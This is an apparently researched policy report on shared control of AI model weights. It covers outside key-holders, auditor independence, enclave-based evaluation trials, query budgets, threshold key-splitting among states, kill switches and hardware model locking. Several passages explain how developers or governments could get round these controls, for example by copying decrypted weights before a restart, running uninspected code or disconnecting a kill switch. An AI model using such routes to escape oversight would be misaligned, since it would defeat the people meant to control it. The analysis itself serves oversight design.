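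The experiment can't show which of the four features mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. They argue that the features depend on each other. A higher fee without repeat measurements, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. They also warn that the colleges might collude with auditors over a longer period.

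An AI developer that chose, paid and could replace its key-holder would recreate Gujarat's usual system. The pressure on the key-holder could be stronger than it was on Gujarat's auditors, because an unfavorable audit only informed a regulator that might not act, while a key-holder's refusal would stop the developer from running a new model. Gujarat's experience also suggests that safeguards such as qualifications, certificates and rotation are not enough if the developer still controls the key-holder's pay.

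### What independent judgement requires

A key-holder can check the code for itself, but the purpose of a request is harder to verify. The developer's stated purpose is only a claim, like the reason codes that Google writes for its own requests. The key-holder could ask for the results of safety tests and the relevant customer contracts, and interview the engineers who wanted the change. It could later compare the stated purpose with records of how the developer used the model. None of this would reliably expose a well-planned lie, but a rule that suspended automatic approvals after a false statement would at least penalize lying.

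The key-holder needs technical staff to read the code and question engineers, and those staff may hope to work for the developer one day. That hope makes them dependent on the developer even if the developer never pays the key-holder. The key-holder could bar its reviewers, for two years after they leave, from working for the companies they reviewed, and pay them for accepting the restriction.

The key-holder's income should be the same whether it approves or refuses. Developers could pay into a common fund under a formula fixed in advance, and the fund could pay the key-holder for several years at a time. At the $9 million a year estimated earlier for 30 staff, a five-year commitment would cost $45 million. The amount has to cover the cost of reviewing requests, since an underfunded key-holder might approve programs without reading them, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings they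 hadn't taken. A fund would not help much if each developer could choose a different key-holder for its next model, because key-holders would then compete for business by being lenient. Either a law or a binding agreement among developers would have to take away that choice.

Random assignment needs adaptation, because the key-holder can't pass its share of the key to a different organisation for every request. It could employ several teams of reviewers and assign one to each developer at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit complex work, where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Two years might be a reasonable compromise for AI systems. The key-holder's directors could serve longer, perhaps for one non-renewable six-year term, with removal only for misconduct.

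Other experts should also check a sample of the key-holder's decisions. With five developers each making 36 requests a year, a 20% sample would mean 36 repeat reviews. If a team made five bad approvals, there would be a 67% chance of at least one being checked. But one bad approval could be enough to lose control of a model, and the sample would miss it 80% of the time. A second team should therefore review the most consequential requests before any approval takes effect. Both teams should start from the developer's original submission, because a second reviewer who reads only the first team's summary could be misled by the same false information.

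Planted tests would be a useful addition. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes the conditions and sees whether the inspector reports the change. An outside examiner could likewise submit a program with a hidden flaw, using a dummy model so that a mistaken approval would release nothing valuable. If a reviewer approved the program, the examiner could investigate whether the reviewer was careless, deceived or dependent on the developer.

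### Refusing too readily

A key-holder insulated from the developer, with guaranteed funding and directors who are hard to dismiss, may instead become slow, arrogant or too cautious. People would blame it for approving a model that caused a disaster, but few would notice the benefits lost when it refused a harmless one.

Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm from approving a dangerous request, and B the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Refusing is better on average when

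p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H and B are equal, the key-holder should refuse only when danger is more likely than not. If H is 100 times B, it should refuse when p is above about 1%. A high refusal rate might therefore be right for a very dangerous model. But a key-holder that ignores B will refuse whenever there is any danger. This can be unsafe as well as wasteful, for example if it blocks a program that repairs a flaw in the one already running.

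A veto also lets the key-holder bargain. The key-holder could demand money for an approval, or a concession unrelated to the request, such as a promise not to sell to the military. In Gujarat, the fixed fee stopped an assigned auditor from openly charging a plant more to spare it a bad report. A fixed fee for the key-holder would give the same protection against demands for money, but not for other concessions.

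The parties could deal with much of this by agreeing in advance on the grounds for refusal and requiring written reasons within a deadline. A demand about military sales would then be invalid unless the agreed grounds covered it. The examiner could plant harmless but unusual requests among the flawed ones and publish how often reviewers refused the harmless requests and approved the flawed ones. Directors who repeatedly refused requests without valid grounds could lose their posts.

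An appeal panel would have to judge those refusals, but it could also be captured or come under pressure from a government. Its powers should probably depend on the model. For a commercial model with many users, the panel could overrule a refusal, since a wrongful one would harm many people. For a dangerous model that the developer had withheld from release, the panel could order a fresh review by different staff but not release the key-holder's share. This would leave some wrongful refusals in place, but that seems better than having a second body that can authorise decryption alone.

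Letting developers switch key-holders would discourage justified refusals as well as needless ones, though developers may argue that it would keep key-holders reasonable with less bureaucracy. In Gujarat, plants could leave a strict auditor for a lenient one, and auditors falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as legal.

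## Trials in which an outside party had to approve use of a model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without seeing it, has organised trials in which a model ran only after both its developer and an outside organisation had approved the code.

### The 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities often want to keep their test questions secret from the developer, partly because the developer could train its next model on them. The developer also wants to keep the model's weights secret from the tester. In 2024 OpenMined tried a way to keep both secret with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute.

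*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied the model. AISI supplied biology questions with answers, and the code that put the questions to the model. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and AISI could not see the weights.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the process:

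1. Each side put its secret material on its own server, together with a made-up imitation in the same format.
2. A researcher used the imitations to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules on what it could use and who would get the results.
3. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed the code and the rules. Both had to sign before anything could run.
4. The two servers sent the weights and the questions over encrypted connections to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which ran the code.
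5. The researcher received the results, and the enclave erased what remained and shut down.

Either Anthropic or AISI could stop the evaluation by refusing to sign. But AISI's veto covered only that evaluation, because Anthropic kept its own copy of the model and could have run it elsewhere without asking anyone.

The model and the questions were already public, so the trial only rehearsed keeping them secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of the 2 trillion in the earlier example. The questions were a five-row sample from a public dataset.

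Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues give a more exact time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, agreeing on and running the computation in a session with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People's work took up the rest, about 96% of the time, even though the model was tiny and there were only five questions.

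Beers and Toner expected that the largest models would require significant engineering work but thought the basic research problems had been solved. They were probably too optimistic. Trask and colleagues listed a research problem that arises only at scale, which is that the timing of messages between many accelerators might reveal secrets about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still said such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they could work for frontier models.

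### The 2026 trial with Google's Gemini

In 2026, two organisations used OpenMined's software to protect real secrets from each other for the first time. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone.

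Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an American institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

In *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), as in 2024, the enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it. The paper adds a way to approve code that contains trade secrets. The owner blacks out the secret parts, and a program checks that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This would help a key-holder, because a developer might refuse to show an outsider all its code.

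The method did not fully work with Gemini because Google's software used proprietary components that were not on any such list, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering for the project. Some of the code therefore ran without inspection. The team told AVERI, which accepted this. AVERI risked exposing its questions, and could reasonably decide that the trial was worth that risk. Accepting uninspected code would be much more serious for a key-holder, since the code might copy the weights out of the enclave.

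AVERI also had to rely on Google for much of the evidence about the enclave. Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot compile an identical copy, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Trask and colleagues trust enclaves on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude against the user. Google both provided the cloud and owned the model. A key-holder meant to restrain Google would want someone else to run the machines, or at least to verify the attestation.

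In this design, whoever launches and pays for the enclave can also turn it off. If the key-holder launched the enclaves for a sensitive model, it could stop the model immediately instead of waiting for the next restart, but it would have to rent the accelerators and bill the developer for them.

### Running larger models in an enclave

Google calls Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "frontier class", but the trial used a single Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 4-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 50 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of machines as the next step.

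McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. The enclave's protections slowed inference by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the auditors attached a tool that records what happens inside the model.

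The difference arises because the accelerators compute at nearly full speed, but every message between them and the main processor has to be encrypted. Normally the main processor can start a long sequence of operations with one instruction. The recording tool makes it send the operations one at a time, which requires far more messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect better software to reduce this slowdown. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves and has an interest in showing that they are fast, but even a 33% slowdown would be tolerable for an occasional audit.

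Computing speed is therefore not the main obstacle at this size. Trask and colleagues found in both 2024 and 2026 that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

### A custodian that approves every query

An earlier demonstration controlled use of a model one query at a time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, published it in November 2023 with Mithril Security, a start-up that builds software for enclaves. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a custodian that owns a valuable model and a borrower that wants to run the model on its own premises. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights.

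1. The custodian ships the borrower a server containing an enclave with no model in it.
2. The custodian starts its own server and sets a budget, the number of queries a user may make.
3. The enclave sends the custodian's server an attestation report. If the report is satisfactory, the custodian sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. A user sends a query. The enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some budget left, runs the model and returns the answer.
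5. When the budget runs out, the enclave asks for more, and the custodian approves or refuses.
6. The custodian can switch off its server at any time, after which every query fails.

With Amazon's key service, a server that already has the data key can keep running the model after the key-holder withdraws consent. In Mithril's design, the weights also stay in the enclave's memory, but the enclave's program checks with the custodian before using them for each query, so a refusal takes effect at the next query. A power cut at the custodian has the same effect, because the program handles no response as a refusal, with no grace period.

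The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) cautions that the system was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on Intel CPUs instead of faster accelerators and some attacks on the hardware still had to be addressed. Mithril no longer maintains the software it built the system on.

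The custodian owned the model, so the demonstration restricted a customer but not the developer. The Future of Life Institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries in this way. To restrict a developer, the developer would have to run its own model as a borrower does, with the key-holder controlling the query budget. The key-holder could do this without having the weights, by supplying its share of the key when the enclave started and then approving or refusing the enclave's requests for more queries.

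### Approving an evaluation, a query or a loading of the weights

The key-holder in the earlier example approved each loading of the weights into one of a developer's 1,000 enclaves, but the organisations in these trials approved other things.

| What the outsider approves | Delay | What the outsider learns | When a refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation (OpenMined, 2024) | 28 minutes, almost all of it people's time | The code, and who gets the results | Before the evaluation starts |
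| One query (Mithril) | One message to the custodian and back | How many queries each user makes | At the next query |
| One loading of the weights (earlier example) | Seconds if automatic, days for new code | The program, the model and the site | At the next restart, up to a week later |

An outside party learns the most about what a model will be used for when it approves an evaluation, because it can see from the code which questions the model will answer, or at least where they come from. This approach suits research on a model that a developer has withheld from release, but it would not suit a commercial service, where customers choose the questions and the code is the same for all of them.

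Mithril's custodian approves each query but only counts queries and does not read them, so the supervision is less close than it sounds. If people had to read them, a service with 10 million queries a day would need more than 20,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, even at one minute per query. Customers would also object to a stranger reading their medical or business questions. An automatic check adds little delay to a single query, but the delay adds up for an AI agent that makes hundreds. If each check took a tenth of a second, a task with 500 queries would take 50 seconds longer.

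A query budget can combine the two approaches. The key-holder permits a fixed number of queries at a time, and the enclave counts them down by itself. If the enclave answers 10,000 queries an hour and each permission covers 60,000, a refusal takes effect within six hours. An outage at the key-holder does no harm if it ends before the current permission runs out. The developer could not refill the budget by restarting the enclave, because a restart would need the key-holder's share of the key. For a dangerous model, the key-holder could permit a few hundred queries at a time and ask for an account of each batch before permitting the next.

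### Refusals without a cost

All the developers in these trials volunteered. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the model's owner could turn down any research question, and they suggest laws that would make owners accept important ones. The trials also depended on help from the developers' engineers, which a law requiring developers to take part would not guarantee. Google's staff, for example, adapted the software for running Gemini and explained which parts outsiders could not inspect.

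The developers also had no reason to cheat. Anthropic would have gained nothing by running GPT-2 without AISI's approval. If AVERI had refused to approve Google's code, Google would have lost an evaluation and some publicity, but its customers would have gone on using Gemini. If a fault stopped a model that earned $10 million a day, and the key-holder took three days to decide whether to approve new code for it, the developer would lose $30 million. That is more than three times the $9 million a year estimated earlier for the key-holder's staff. No trial has tested how a developer's managers, lawyers and engineers would behave under that pressure.

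A more demanding trial could test this without a real dispute. A developer could put one of its own models under joint approval for three months and offer a large reward to any of its engineers who got the model to run without the key-holder's consent. The engineers would have the same passwords, physical access and knowledge of the code as a hostile developer. The key-holder could also refuse a few genuine requests, chosen at random, and uphold each refusal for a day. This would disrupt the developer's work and show whether anyone tried to get round a refusal or have it reversed.

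### Voting on how a model is used

OpenMined has proposed giving many more people a say. A US government agency had asked for comments on models with openly available weights, and OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* argued that developers need not choose between publishing the weights and keeping sole control. A developer could load the model into an enclave that permits a use only if a group of voters approves it. The enclave can enforce any voting rule that a program can express, and OpenMined gives several examples:

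- A company, a national regulator and an ethics committee each have a vote, and any two can approve a use.
- Thousands of people vote, and a use needs the support of a fixed percentage.
- Any two people out of millions can approve a use, so the model is almost as available as if the developer had published it.

OpenMined conceded that the complete system did not yet exist. The argument is sound about counting votes, since a program can apply any voting rule. But an intruder could ignore the vote if the enclave held the whole key. Dividing the key among the voters would guard against this, though a threshold scheme supports fewer voting rules.

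Some of these rules would do little to restrain a developer. The first is a 2-of-3 scheme, so the company needs only one other key-holder to agree. Under the third, two of the company's own employees could approve anything.

A vote among thousands would be much harder to control, but it would take a lot of people's time. If 5,000 people each spent ten minutes on every one of the 36 decisions a year in the earlier example, that would add up to 30,000 hours a year, or about 17 full-time jobs. Ten minutes is also far too short to review a program that might leak the weights, so most voters would have to follow a recommendation, and whoever wrote it would have much of the power. Publishing enough detail for an informed vote could also expose trade secrets or security flaws.

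OpenMined also suggests giving different voters control over different abilities. DeepMind's RETRO, an experimental language model, looked up much of its knowledge in a separate database and performed about as well as GPT-3, a model 25 times its size. A developer could keep sensitive biology in a separate database, and biosecurity specialists could vote on access to that database alone. A key-holder could then refuse one kind of use without blocking others, as long as the main model had not learned the same biology during training.

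OpenMined says that if a company shares control of a model with just one other organisation, the model is "still fundamentally a closed-source AI". By that standard, control by a developer and one independent key-holder would still be narrow. The second organisation can prevent some misuse, but the public has no more say than before. A legislature or an elected assembly could give the public a say without a public vote on each request, by setting the grounds on which the key-holder may refuse and appointing its directors. People with the time and training would still review the code.

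## Proposals to divide decryption of model weights among states

A company, regulator or ethics committee that votes on the use of a model has to obey the government of the country where it operates. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would instead give governments control of decryption. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

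The project would resemble Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Member countries would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought suggests nine founding members:

- The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes".
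- The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the production of advanced chips.

The project would encrypt the model's weights and give a part to each founder. Decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought wants this rule to guard against the United States defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI.

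Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted copy of the note, suggests Shamir's threshold scheme. If the project applied the scheme to the weights, each share would be as large as the model, so nine founders would need 36 terabytes in total to store the 4-terabyte model in the earlier example. Dividing the data key would be simpler, because each share would be only 32 bytes.

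Forethought proposes dividing the key only "if technically feasible". It describes its note as work in progress, and the author doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research further. The author is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, and has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the note. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the divided key. But the note specifies the key-holders and a threshold, so readers can work out which combinations of them could decrypt the weights.

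### Six founders out of nine

With nine founders and a two-thirds threshold, any six founders could decrypt the weights and any four could prevent it. If three founders lost their shares, the other six could still decrypt. The Five Eyes countries would need one more founder to decrypt the weights, while the four chipmaking countries could block decryption together.

To decrypt the weights against its allies' wishes, the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to give way. If each had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least five would give way is about 6%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 36%. A government can't serve a court order on another government as it could on a company, but several of these countries rely on the United States for their defence and might give way together.

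With equal shares, six of the other founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States. The voting rules give the United States far more power than the key shares do. Votes depend on investment, and the United States has 52% while the other eight founders have 15% combined. It could therefore decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could veto any of these, because all the other voters together have at most 48%.

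The table assumes that the other eight founders invest equal amounts.

| Group | Share of votes | Enough founders to decrypt? | Enough votes for a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | No |
| Six other founders | 11% | Yes | No |
| United States and five other founders | 61% | Yes | No |
| All nine founders | 67% | Yes | Yes, barely |

The two rules could conflict. Six founders could have the means to deploy a model without the legal right to do so. The United States could also win an ordinary vote for a use of the model that four founders could then block by withholding their shares.

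The American share of the votes may also exceed its nominal 52%. Other investors can buy up to 23% of the project, but companies get no votes. If companies bought all of that 23% and the votes attached to it lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Forethought's main proposal would still require two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

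The project could bring the two rules closer together by requiring the American share for every decryption. It would split the data key into two random-looking shares, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five could restore it. Decryption would still require six founders, always including the United States. The United States could therefore block decryption by itself, and the project would need a secure backup of the American share. The American government would probably insist on something like this before joining.

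### Kill switches for models already running

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. The servers there would hold decrypted weights in memory whenever they trained or ran the model. If the US government seized those servers, it could keep using the model without anyone's consent and copy the decrypted weights before the next restart.

Forethought therefore proposes kill switches in the data centres for the leaders of all the founding members to use. If a switch cut the power, the chips would lose the weights from memory, and restarting the model would require key shares from six founders. If the key were not divided, the United States could restart the model by turning the power back on.

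An off switch stops working once someone disconnects it. One solution is to make the chips stop unless they keep receiving permission. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes operating licences, which are signed permissions that a chip needs to run, and suggests that groups of states could use them to veto each other's AI computing. If each licence lasted a day, cutting the connection would stop the chips within a day. However, the United States could copy the weights during that day unless the chips also prevented copying.

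Other governments could misuse the switches too. If any one of the nine could shut down the project, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or in bad faith, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be 8.6% a year. Requiring two governments to act would cut that chance to 0.3%, but two would then have to agree on a shutdown before the United States could copy the weights.

Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy those chips. This would limit how widely the United States could use a seized model, but the United States would still have the model. About 50 accelerators could hold the 4-terabyte example, a tiny fraction of what such a project would own.

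Whether the United States would want to defect depends on what it expected to gain. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs that can either keep an agreement or break it. In a simplified version of their calculation, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth w, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first bloc to defect wins with probability q, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability c, defecting pays when

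(1 − c) × q × w > 1

With w at 1.5 and q at 75%, a country gains by defecting only if the chance of catastrophe is below 11%, close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie give. But a country with half the project's computing power on its soil might put its chance of winning, q, at 90%. It would then gain by defecting unless the chance of catastrophe was at least 26%, so the agreement would be least stable for the country that the key is meant to restrain.

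### Model locking

Model locking is meant to prevent anyone from copying readable weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for a "pause button" on AI development. Chips would encrypt the weights during training. The developer could train and test the model, but could not deploy it elsewhere until an outside body released a decryption key. This body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. The release could also require joint authorisation by several parties, as in Forethought's proposal.

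Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In that design, a tamper-proof enclosure contains an AI chip and a secure processor that controls everything going in and out:

1. The secure processors on all the chips keep a running total of the computation that has gone into the model.
2. Once the total passes a threshold, they stop the weights from leaving the enclosures unless only other chips of the same kind can decrypt them.
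3. The developer saves the encrypted weights on ordinary disks.
4. The developer, or whoever controls the key, decides which of these special chips can decrypt and run the model. The chips can also insist on particular safeguards.
5. If someone tries to open an enclosure, sensors make the chip erase its secrets and disable itself permanently, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

This addresses readable copies left over from training. In the earlier example of a 100-day training run, the copy from day 95 would be encrypted too. But the threshold has to be low, because if the chips began to encrypt the weights only halfway through, the developer could keep a readable copy from day 50.

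The developer would also still have its code and training data, so it could train a second model on ordinary chips. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore need a law restricting large or risky training runs to chips with the locking mechanism.

They acknowledge that model locking does not stop the original developer from misusing its own model. The chips must decrypt the weights to train the model, and the developer could use the same chips to run it, perhaps to automate its own research or attack a competitor. In an international project, the country hosting the data centre might be able to do the same.

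The secure processor could reduce this risk by blocking unapproved instructions. For instance, it might allow only the training program and 10,000 test queries a day. Petrie and colleagues want any change to the processor's software to need signatures from a set number of authorised parties. If those parties were the nine founding governments, the developer would need six of them to agree before it could use the training chips for anything else.

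### Hardware that is not ready

Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors, and some have the highest US security certification. AI chips produce much more heat than these processors and have more external connections. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected that developing enclosures for AI chips would take several years, and they did not know whether a state could break into the best enclosures.

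The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the technology was not yet available. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described hardware that keeps custody of weights as a research goal, although it identified a use for such hardware in international agreements.

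Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that model locking needs one to five years of research, citing *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). But the estimate in that paper appears to be for keeping weights inside the data centre where the developer trained them, which mainly requires strong security and continuous monitoring, not new chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips designed to be the only ones able to decrypt a model may not be secure enough. The timetable for model locking is therefore more uncertain than the one-to-five-year estimate implies.

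Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a few monitored locations. Security there would have to protect the weights from the host country as well as outside thieves, so other countries would need to help run it.

States would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification, and that every chip could contain both. The chip would lock if the two gave different outputs, so neither bloc could use a hidden flaw in its own processor. This would raise the cost, perhaps from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. The blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around both processors.

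*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, in which participants train and run a model together, but each processes only part of it and none ever has all the weights. If nine countries each ran one part, one country's refusal would take effect at the next query, because the other eight could not finish the computation.

Distance would make this slow. Signals in optical fibre would take about 200 milliseconds to travel 40,000 kilometres between the countries. If they had to make that trip for every token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than three minutes. That might be acceptable for a few sensitive uses, but not for a commercial service. Any one country could also stop the model, whereas under Forethought's rule it would take four countries to stop it.

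### Deadlock and emergencies

If each founder independently had an 80% chance of approving a request, the chance of getting at least six approvals would be 91%. If each had a 60% chance, it would be only 48%. The founders might therefore deadlock even when most of them wanted to go ahead.

Deadlock is an acceptable risk for a new and possibly dangerous model. Forethought wants the project to be able to slow down at crucial moments, and thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. Routine restarts could follow an automatic policy, as in the earlier example, so deadlock would mainly delay new models and new code.

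Deadlock over repairs is more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw in the chips that enforce an agreement, then withholds its signature from the update that would fix it. Every other state would remain bound by the rules. With a threshold of six out of nine, no single founder could block the update, but four together could. A lower threshold for repairs would help, but it would also make it easier to pass off a harmful update as a repair.

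Some states may worry more about losing access to a model than about how others use it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state could irreversibly place an encrypted model on other states' secure chips. Those states could run the model privately but not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This would prevent deadlock, since nobody would need further permission, but it would also remove the power to stop a particular use later.

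Six leaders in distant time zones might need hours to agree on a response to an emergency such as a cyberattack. At noon in London in December, it is 7 a.m. in Washington, 9 p.m. in Tokyo and 1 a.m. the next day in Wellington. The founders could prepare by approving defensive uses in advance. They could also let three founders suspend a model for a few days but require six to deploy one.

### Espionage

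Forethought lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of involving more countries. The key shares themselves would add little risk. If a foreign intelligence agency had a 10% chance of stealing any one founder's share, its chance of stealing six or more would be about 0.006%, assuming the thefts were independent.

The data centres are the larger problem because they contain decrypted weights. If each site had a 2% chance of theft per year, using nine sites instead of one would raise the project's annual risk from 2% to about 17%. Using fewer sites would give better protection against spies, but it would also give the host countries more power over the others.

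Government involvement could also make each site more secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government assistance, developers may be unable to prevent theft by states. A project backed by nine governments could use their intelligence agencies and vetting systems, although a spy might still get in through the government with the weakest security.

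### Models outside the project

Dividing the key would not restrict published models or those trained by countries outside the agreement. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) accept that secure chips could probably govern only the models that need the most computing power, because some people will always have access to other chips.

Forethought proposes keeping the project well ahead of everyone else. Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Countries outside the project that also stayed below this limit would get cheap access to some of its models and a share of its profits. Countries that refused would lose access to AI-related trade.

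A fixed limit would become less useful as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take an eighth as many after three years, and training it would no longer require permission. Forethought would let the project change the limit, but each reduction would restrict more companies and be harder to enforce. The divided key could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps long enough to prepare defences, but not prevent it permanently.

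### What the law requires

In December 2026, none of the main AI laws in force or about to take effect required developers to use an outside key-holder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders. The developer chooses the measures, and its own managers decide which uses are authorised.

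A developer could choose to include an outside key-holder in its framework. Bypassing the key-holder would then be unlawful, because SB 53 penalises developers that break their own frameworks. But the developer could remove a key-holder that had become inconvenient by revising its framework, as long as it published the changes and gave reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An Illinois law, SB 315, will add annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a developer's security was poor but could not refuse a decryption. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but it also leaves the keys with the developer.

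The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule announced in January 2025, came closer to controlling how companies could use weights. Petrie and colleagues write that it would have made some overseas data centres allow access to export-controlled models only through a "narrow, well-defined API", an interface for sending requests to a model. But it would not have given an outside party a share of the key, and the US government abandoned it in May 2025.
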